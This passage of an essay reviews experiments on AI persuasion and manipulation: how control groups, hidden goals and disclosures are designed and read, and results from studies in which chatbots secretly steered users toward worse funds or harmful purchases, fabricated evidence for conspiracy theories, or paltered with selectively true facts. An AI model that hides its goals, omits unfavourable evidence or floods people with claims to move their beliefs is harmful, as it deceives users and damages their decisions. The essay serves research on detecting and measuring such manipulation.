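An experiment can show how a conversation affects people like the investment user on average, by giving some of them the conversation and the others something else. It can't show what she herself would have thought without the chat.

### The usual steps

Most experiments on AI persuasion run in much the same order:

1. Each participant rates a belief or preference, usually from 0 to 100.
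2. A computer assigns the participants to groups at random.
3. One group talks to the model while a control group does something else, such as reading.
4. Everyone gives the rating again.
5. Everyone makes a choice that costs something, such as giving up part of a bonus.
6. The researchers reveal whatever they concealed, which is called the debrief.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, but people who quit partway can make them differ again. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, checked for this problem in two experiments on warnings about chatbots. In one, 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out after assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who saw the fullest warning. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.064), but if warnings drive away the most suspicious people,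 the remaining warned group will be more trusting than the unwarned group.

Researchers need the first rating to measure a shift, and a control group to estimate how much of that shift the chatbot caused. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's initial view. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, so some participants would have moved towards the chatbot's side anyway. The same drift occurs in a control group, so researchers can correct for it by subtracting the control group's shift.

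The experiment includes a choice with a cost because people can change what they say without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how they would split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a person, and a control group had no discussion. Each group had about 150 people. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. One flaw in the design is that only the groups that received advice stated a preference before the discussion, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

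### What the control group subtracts

The experiment closest to the invented case is in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index and differed only in their fees. The first fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the second took 6 units and 3%. An investor paying in 100 units at a time keeps the equivalent of 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units with the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second, so the second is better however the index moves. For an investor paying in 45 units at a time, the first is better. Each investor therefore had a right answer that didn't depend on her appetite for risk.

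The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the two funds, picked at random, and did not tell investors about the instructions. When they asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so inability to identify the better fund doesn't explain why it promoted the worse one.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when advised to | Chose the better fund when advised against it |
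|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant on commission, with the commission disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

The 34.4% can support different claims, depending on what it is compared with. Compared with no advice, the chatbot lowered the figure by 29 percentage points. Compared with the same chatbot promoting the better fund, the gap is 53 points, but 24 of those points come from the help the other group received. The bank's chatbot lowered the figure by about 14 points more than a human on commission did, which measures what AI adds to ordinary salesmanship.

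None of these figures is the size of the manipulation, because the chatbot was free to use honest arguments about fees as well as tricks. Different control groups subtract different things:

| Control group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No information or advice | Everything the conversation added, including plain facts |
| The same facts as static text | The effect of having a conversation |
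| A neutral assistant | The effect of the assistant taking a side, plus the loss of neutral help |
| A human with the same goal | What AI adds to human persuasion |
| An open advocate with the same goal | What concealment and manipulative tactics add to honest advocacy |

Only a comparison with the open advocate isolates the effect of manipulation. In the investment case, the open advocate would be the same model, but it would tell the user that the company wants it to promote the risky fund and then make the best honest case for that fund. If as many people bought the fund from the open advocate as from the secret one, the secrecy and the tactics would have made no difference to sales. They could still have wronged users, which is process harm.

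### Separating the hidden goal from the tactics

A simple comparison between the open advocate and a manipulative assistant changes two things at once, because the manipulative assistant both hides its goal and uses tactics. A 2 by 2 design separates them by testing every combination. Suppose it produced these invented results, as the share of users who buy the risky fund:

| | Tactics barred | Tactics allowed |
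|---|---|---|
| Goal disclosed | 30% | 35% |
| Goal hidden | 40% | 55% |

With the open advocate, at the top left, 30% of people bought the fund. Hiding the goal adds 10 points when tactics are barred, and allowing tactics adds 5 points when the goal is disclosed. If these effects added up, doing both would give 45%. The actual figure is 55%, and statisticians call the extra 10 points an interaction. It means tactics work better on people who don't know what the assistant wants. The 30% includes both people who found the open case convincing and people who would have bought the fund anyway, and a fifth group with no advice would separate the two.

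An assistant that announces its own goal will probably argue differently afterwards, so experimenters should disclose the goal on the page around the chat, outside the model's input, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did. They also need to check the transcripts for manipulative tactics, even if they tell the model to avoid them, because Google DeepMind's model sometimes used such tactics when instructed not to deceive. They should check, too, that the assistant gave every group the same facts.

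The design also needs many participants. With purchase rates around 40%, a two-group experiment needs about 750 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 3,000.

Orchinik and Rand's first experiment was similar. In it, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which argued either from facts or from emotion. Some participants saw a warning that language models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. The warning lowered a combined score of attitudes and a donation choice by 1.8 points out of 100. In pooled data from this experiment and a second one on 15 other political questions, warnings cut the shift in attitudes by 48%, with no significant variation between topics or styles of argument. But an emotional appeal isn't necessarily manipulative, and the warning didn't include the chatbot's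 goal.

It is not yet clear what a disclosure has to contain. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, and also telling participants which side the chatbot would take brought the reduction to only 3.5. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved the shift by quoting the chatbot's instructions. Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice, and this made no difference. Perhaps people need to be told that the argument will be one-sided, not just that someone is being paid. The fees in that study were also hard to compare, so investors who distrusted the chatbot may have had little other information to use.

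### Reading an odds ratio

Google DeepMind reports the results of its experiments as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 25% of a control group buys the risky fund, compared with 40% of those who talked to the assistant. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- Odds with the assistant: 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.667
- Odds in the control group: 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.333
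- Odds ratio: 0.667 ÷ 0.333 = 2.0

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Here the odds ratio is 2.0, but the share of people who bought the fund is only 1.6 times as high (40% versus 25%), or 15 extra buyers per 100 users.

The same odds ratio can describe a much smaller effect. If 5% of the control group had bought the fund, an odds ratio of 2.0 would raise the share to about 9.5%, or fewer than 5 extra buyers per 100 people. Readers need the control group's rate to know how large the effect was.

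### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest experiments on manipulation so far are the nine that Akbulut and colleagues ran with Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India) and ran separate studies of public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants gave a rating and then joined one of three groups of roughly equal size. One group turned over information cards that favoured one side. Another talked for at least five turns to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to argue for one side without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. The third talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues call these two sets of instructions non-explicit and explicit steering.

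In the policy studies, people answered questions about policies such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters in the United States. In the finance studies, they split an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they compared two fictitious supplements, one stronger and one with less risk of side effects.

The team counted two kinds of changed belief. People who already leaned towards the model's side, or were exactly neutral, counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone at 60 had to reach 80. People who started on the other side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. The investment user's move from 40 to 80 would be a flip. These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a much larger move from 10 to 45 isn't counted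 as a change.

Participants then faced two choices. One was whether to commit in principle to signing a petition or consulting a financial or health adviser. In the other, which involved money, they could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a small extra bonus on the investment split they had chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

These percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published, with the three countries combined:

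| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
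| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for the trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance, where the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs, compared with the cards, was 4.76 with tactics and 3.53 without. Even in finance, the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was less than three times as high with tactics (49%) as with the cards (17%). On policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs and led to more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not significant.

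In policy and finance, effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief. The finance result that involved money is also hard to interpret, because participants staked the bonus on their own final split. The 62% could therefore include people who had resisted the model and felt sure of their choice, as well as people who had followed its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. If so, some of the effect in finance could be learning.

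#### How much the tactics added

In nine of the twelve rows, the two versions of the model did not differ significantly. The exceptions were strengthened beliefs in finance and both measures of belief in health. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that using more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful.

That is fair, but it doesn't show that the tactics did nothing. The version with tactics did better in all twelve rows before rounding, although sometimes by only a tenth of a point. The rows are not independent, because the same people supplied both beliefs and choices, but the consistent direction is still some evidence of a small effect. The studies could also have missed a moderate effect. For flipped beliefs on policy, the version with tactics was ahead by 3 or 4 points, with a rough 95% interval from 3 points behind to nearly 10 points ahead.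 The model that wasn't instructed to use the tactics also sometimes used them anyway, so the studies didn't compare tactics with no tactics.

#### The health result

In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened the beliefs of 50% of people, significantly fewer than the 58% for the cards (p = 0.041 after adjustment for multiple tests). It also flipped fewer beliefs, but that difference was not significant. When also given tactics, the model matched the cards on strengthened beliefs and flipped more beliefs than they did.

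Akbulut and colleagues offer two explanations. The model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it was given. Participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful in health than elsewhere. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive, because the team presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views.

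The cards probably explain a good part of the difference between health and finance. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance. With tactics, the model strengthened the beliefs of 59% in health and 49% in finance. The odds ratio is still much lower in health (1.04) than in finance (4.76), because it compares the model with the cards in each domain. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the studies, reports that the AI was least effective on health, but that result is relative to the cards. The studies had no group that read nothing, so they can't show how much either the cards or the model moved people.

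#### Differences between countries

The countries differed on every outcome in every domain. Most of the differences involved India, which differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American samples differed from each other in five of twelve. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

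Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, but they combined all three groups before comparing the countries, so these figures include people who only read cards. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition or spend a bonus regardless of what they had read. To show that the model had a different effect in India, the team would need to measure the difference between the model and the cards within each country, then compare those differences.

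#### What the studies measured

No group in any of the nine studies was told the model's goal. The studies therefore cover only the hidden-goal row of the 2 by 2 design, which they compare with one-sided cards. Their results don't rule out that an honest advocate might have changed just as many minds.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their study took place online, removed from real life, and caused no real harm. They tested only text conversations between one person and one model, which provides little evidence about manipulation of groups, manipulation through voice or video, or highly personalised attempts on vulnerable people. They also did not study companionship, romance or mental health, where manipulation might work differently. King adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

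### A neutral assistant as the control

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used a neutral assistant as the control, where Google DeepMind used cards. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase could be a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, or one whose subscription made it expensive later.

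Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to help. The hidden-goal agent had instructions to steer participants to a particular harmful option. It got 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and a list of established manipulation strategies.

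| Agent | Switched to a harmful option: shopping | Switched to a harmful option: emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28% or 36% | 13% |
| Hidden goal | 61% or 62% | 42% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 60% | 42% |

The paper's abstract and results section give different figures for two of the shopping groups. In both shopping and emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option at nearly the same rate whether or not the manipulative agent had the list of strategies. Compared with the manipulative agent without the list, the one with it had a larger effect on how highly people rated its hidden choice in shopping problems, but a smaller effect in emotional problems.

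Comparing the manipulative agents with a neutral agent makes the harm look larger than comparing them with a no-advice group would. In shopping, the neutral agent moved 32% of people to the good option, compared with about 5% for the manipulative agents, so some of the gap comes from good advice that the manipulated group missed. Greubel and colleagues could separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of good advice because they also had a group of investors who received no advice, but Sabour and colleagues could not.

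They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, without sophisticated tactics. But their hidden-goal agent was given the user's personality traits and told to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The comparison therefore shows only that giving such an agent a list of strategies added little to its influence. The list may even have made the agent's motive easier to notice, since 29% of people who shopped with the strategy-equipped agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the hidden-goal agent. With about 39 people for each agent in each kind of problem, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit from the list.

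### Hiding a goal from participants

An experiment on hidden goals has to hide a goal from participants, so they can't give fully informed consent. Researchers usually compromise by telling them that some details are being withheld, as Shen and colleagues did, and explaining everything at the end.

Withholding a fact is easier to defend than telling a lie, and experiments have done both. Greubel and colleagues didn't tell participants that the chatbot had a side. Google DeepMind told people in its finance and health studies that they were testing a new platform, and invented the campaign groups that asked for donations. It also stopped participants from leaving the browser window during the task so they couldn't look up the groups. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and every participant had to watch a video and pass a quiz about the true purpose before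 finishing. In a 2 by 2 design, the groups with a hidden goal would need this kind of deception and these safeguards, but the open-advocate group wouldn't.

Researchers also have to keep the harm small, since no ethics committee should let them cause the *significant* harm that European law is concerned with. This limits what they can find. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, an investor who paid in 100 units at a time lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse fund. The experiment can't show whether people would guard their real savings more carefully, or whether an assistant that could sway them on a trivial choice could also sway them on a serious one.

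Experiments also often leave out the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues screened out anyone with a reported mental or physical health condition. They were right to do so, but their results may understate the danger to a lonely or anxious user. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically on more serious matters, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

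Debriefing participants also makes it hard to test whether a manipulated belief lasts. Earlier experiments cited by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that changes made by a chatbot can last for weeks, so researchers would have to leave people deceived for that long. If they debrief everyone immediately, a later survey measures how well the debrief worked.

That survey is still worth doing, because telling someone she was manipulated may not undo the change. Researchers could ask the investment user for her estimate immediately after the debrief and again a month later, and compare it with the estimates of people who never spoke to the assistant. If hers was still higher, the debrief would have failed to undo the experiment's effect on her. For harmless topics, they could ask people to agree in advance to a delayed explanation, then debrief half of them immediately and half after the second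 survey. The difference between the halves would show how much of the influence lasts when nobody corrects it.

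## Testing whether the evidence justified the change of mind

A controlled experiment can show that a conversation changed people's beliefs, but not whether their beliefs ought to have changed. If the investment user heard strong evidence, she may have been right to end up at 80%. Rational persuasion should move people about as far as the evidence warrants. It should also tend to work better for true claims than for false ones, since there is usually more good evidence for the truth.

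### What five true findings are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can put a number on how far she should have moved. It needs a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is how much more likely that finding would be if the risky fund is going to beat the safe one than if it isn't. The rule then works on odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

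Suppose the assistant cites five true findings in favour of the risky fund, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The user starts at 40%, so her starting odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67.

| Favourable findings heard | Odds | Chance that the risky fund wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 4 | 3.38 | 77% |
| 5 | 5.06 | 84% |

A listener who trusts the assistant should end up at about 84%, so the user was slightly cautious in stopping at 80%. But suppose the assistant left out five unfavourable findings of equal strength. Each would divide her odds by 1.5, and together they would bring her odds back to 0.67, a probability of 40%. The full record therefore doesn't justify her move to 80%, even though every sentence the assistant said would pass a fact-check.

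The calculation assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that for someone who already knew which fund would win, learning one finding would not make any other more or less likely. Real findings often overlap. A high five-year return, a top ranking and an industry award may all reflect the same two good years. If the five findings were one finding in five wordings, they would justify only a single step, from 40% to 50%. A listener who counted them separately would become much too confident, even if the assistant had left nothing out.

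She also has to assume that the five findings are a fair sample. If she knew that the assistant would produce five points in the fund's favour whatever its record, she would learn almost nothing from them and should stay near 40%. This may partly explain why disclosing the chatbot's aim halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Of the chatbot's claims, 95.7% passed an accuracy check, so the people who discounted them were mostly discounting true statements. That was still sensible, because an advocate's true statements give little indication of what the advocate has left out.

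Nobody can look up a likelihood ratio for most of what a chatbot says, and it is unclear what the right one would be for an argument about, say, rent control. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far language models defer to their users, uses Bayes' rule as its standard, but applies it to probabilities that the models state. Doing the same with people would mean asking them for a lot of probabilities. Researchers therefore mostly use less direct tests.

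### Checking each claim

The most obvious test is whether the persuader's claims are true. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which in most cases was trying to persuade them. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers scored a subset, and their scores correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (r = 0.84). GPT-4o scored 81% of the claims above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

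The team also randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

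The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The most persuasive set-ups made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, while the average set-up made about 6 and got 16% wrong.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence that false claims didn't persuade people, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive, which is stronger evidence. The errors look more like a by-product of producing many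 claims quickly.

Fact-checking each claim can't detect selective truth, which was also the main gap in the lists of tactics. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) calls this "paltering", defines it as the strategic use of partial truths to mislead, and includes it among the things to label in a model's text. But an LLM judge may not notice it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accepted unsupported rumours after reading only truthful posts, and that a judge model reviewing the same posts still accepted more than half of them.

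Comparing the transcript with the full record would reveal the omissions. This is feasible for two funds with published accounts, but for a political question, people would disagree about what belongs in the record.

### Arguing for true and false positions

Another approach is to have the same model argue for true positions with some people and false ones with others. If people respond to the quality of the evidence, the model should persuade more of them when it argues for the true positions.

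Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies of this kind with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In every study except the third, its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

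| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

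When the models were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two studies, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it, and its arguments as stronger. Lying more didn't clearly make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude lied least and raised belief most, while Gemini lied most and raised it least. With three models this could easily be chance, but it fits the finding that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones.

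Arguments for the truth did better on two other measures. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against their theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for a theory, they raised that proportion by only 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

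The participants had no firm view, and the chatbot gave them invented facts that all supported the false theory. Someone who trusted it and followed Bayes' rule perfectly would also have moved towards that theory, so the belief results don't show that people are bad at weighing evidence. The results do show that people couldn't tell which facts were real in conversations that mostly lasted between five and ten minutes. The participants may have reasoned well but been deceived about the facts.

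Questions with agreed answers make a cleaner test because nobody can dispute which side was right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a ten-question quiz and paid both the persuaders and the quiz takers, so being misled cost the quiz takers money. Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment also had right answers. The chatbot's bad advice moved choices at least as much as its good advice, so that experiment showed no sign of an advantage for the truth either.

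*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's confidence in their own answer affects whether they are more easily persuaded of right answers than wrong ones. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. When participants were unsure of their answer, an AI adviser persuaded them 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment with questions that people felt sure about, the AI succeeded 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a marginally significant difference (p = 0.06). Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The gap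 looks larger for humans, but the experiment was too small to establish that it is.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that is always wrong. An AI argued for the wrong answer in four conversations, then disputed an answer that the participant had gotten right with high confidence. If participants had seen the right answer after each earlier conversation, the AI talked only 21% of them out of that answer, compared with 67% for an AI that had been right four times. Without that feedback, the AI that had been wrong succeeded 48% of the time, and the one that had been right did no better, at 38%. An investor mostly lacks such feedback, because she won't find out for five years whether the advice was good, and even then she may not know whether the adviser was wrong or just unlucky.

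### Taking away the freedom to mislead

A researcher can also forbid the model to mislead and see how much of its influence remains. Costello and colleagues did this in their third study by telling GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction did little or nothing to weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9.

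Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore explain roughly the fall from 11.9 to 7.6, and the conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory explain the rest.

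The comparison is weaker because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two sets of instructions. The third study used a separate sample with an average age of 48, compared with 59 in the second. The age difference probably matters little, since age didn't predict how easily people were persuaded, but the team did not preregister the third study separately and treats its results as exploratory.

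The remaining 7.6 points are more worrying, because only 5.9% of the model's claims were false under the accuracy instruction, yet it still made people more confident in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues think the model paltered, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would have explained them. They distinguish the "local" truth of each claim, which is mostly what an accuracy instruction enforces, from the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims are supposed to support.

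For the same reason, an accuracy instruction would not change the investment assistant's statements, which are already true. A tester would need a stricter rule, such as requiring the assistant to mention any finding that would noticeably change a reasonable buyer's estimate. If the assistant's effect on users disappeared under that rule, the effect had depended on what the assistant left out.

Some models apply a rule of this kind without being told to. In the fourth study, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, as the other models were. When assigned to argue for a conspiracy theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 63%, and refused in 16%. People assigned to hear its case for a theory ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro complied between 88% and 97% of the time, so this behavior depends on developers'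 choices and doesn't simply come with greater ability.

Corrections also worked. After each conversation that promoted a theory, participants learned that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot went through the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about the ethics of such experiments, but it does not settle whether people follow the evidence, because the result would be the same if they simply believed whichever chatbot they had talked to last. This kind of correction also works only when there are false claims to rebut. For the investment user, the second chatbot would have to supply the five missing findings instead.

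### Persuasion by many facts

If people can't easily tell true claims from false ones, a persuader who makes many claims may have an advantage, however good or bad the claims are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, think this is why AI systems beat expert human persuaders. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, they compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours researching them.

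The team then brought 43 of the debaters back and coached them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They also limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent about a minute and a half apart. Under those limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

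The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies they went from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. The limits also changed more than the number of claims, since people who talked to the slowed AI had shorter messages to read and more time to think between them.

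There is a reasonable case that being persuaded by 37 facts is rational. Under Bayes' rule, each additional relevant and independent fact should move a listener a little further. People in these experiments also responded to facts more than to most other methods. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reported on election studies in which chatbots were far less persuasive when told not to use facts. If AI were persuading people mainly by exploiting their emotions, barring it from using facts should have reduced its persuasiveness less.

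The evidence may not have justified the change of mind, because people had little time to check it. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims works out at one every 23 seconds, including the time people spent typing. Nobody can check claims at that rate, and people didn't seem to notice the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a rapid stream of claims could leave people "drowning in information", unable to work out what matters most.

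Also, 37 claims about one policy are unlikely to be independent of one another. Many will restate or depend on the same few facts, and a listener who counts each claim as new evidence will change their mind too much.

The 2026 study can't settle the question because its data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little real support. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The first explanation is close to rational persuasion. The last involves the kind of mental shortcut mentioned in El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, although a model can benefit from a shortcut without trying to exploit it.

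An experiment could separate them. One group of investors would hear the five findings about the risky fund, and another would hear the same five along with twenty rewordings and trivial additions. The evidence would be practically the same, so careful listeners in both groups should reach nearly the same estimate. If the second group ended up much more confident, the number of claims would explain the difference.

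The researchers' follow-up survey gives slight evidence that people had thought the AI's arguments through. Beliefs that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, so if AI had overwhelmed people's judgement, its effect might have faded faster than that of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, though, 1.9 of AI's original 12.9 points remained, compared with 0.4 of 7.3 points for humans. The evidence is only slight because both effects had mostly gone and the human one was too small to distinguish from zero.

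### Comparison with balanced deliberation

All of these tests are hardest to apply to questions of policy, where there may be no correct answer to compare people's beliefs with. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest comparing a model's influence with that of a process most people would accept as fair. They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. It works like this:

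1. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of proposals.
2. The citizens read briefing materials that experts have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. They answer the same survey again.

The difference between the surveys shows how opinion moves when people hear several sides and have time to think. If conversations with a model move opinion the same way, that is some reason to think the model's influence is benign. A shift in a very different direction is a reason to investigate.

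Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax, climate policy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed one of the polls' topics and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the entire system prompt for the policy conversations was an instruction not to reveal the model's name or maker.

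Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for the questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear among the people who talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but stayed about the same after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models told people what they wanted to hear more than a political opponent would have.

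A deliberative poll isn't neutral. Someone has to choose the experts and the contents of the briefing materials, which raises the same selection problem as the investment assistant. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, and add that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition and that all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much. A model could also do better than a poll by giving people important information that the briefing left out, and the benchmark would then count its influence as suspect. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences from the polls case by case, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model, and advise against training models to match the polls.

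I would be wrong to treat these concessions as fatal, since a biased standard whose biases are public is still more useful than none.

The organisers publish their briefing materials, so critics can at least argue about what is in them, whereas the investment user never sees what her assistant left out.

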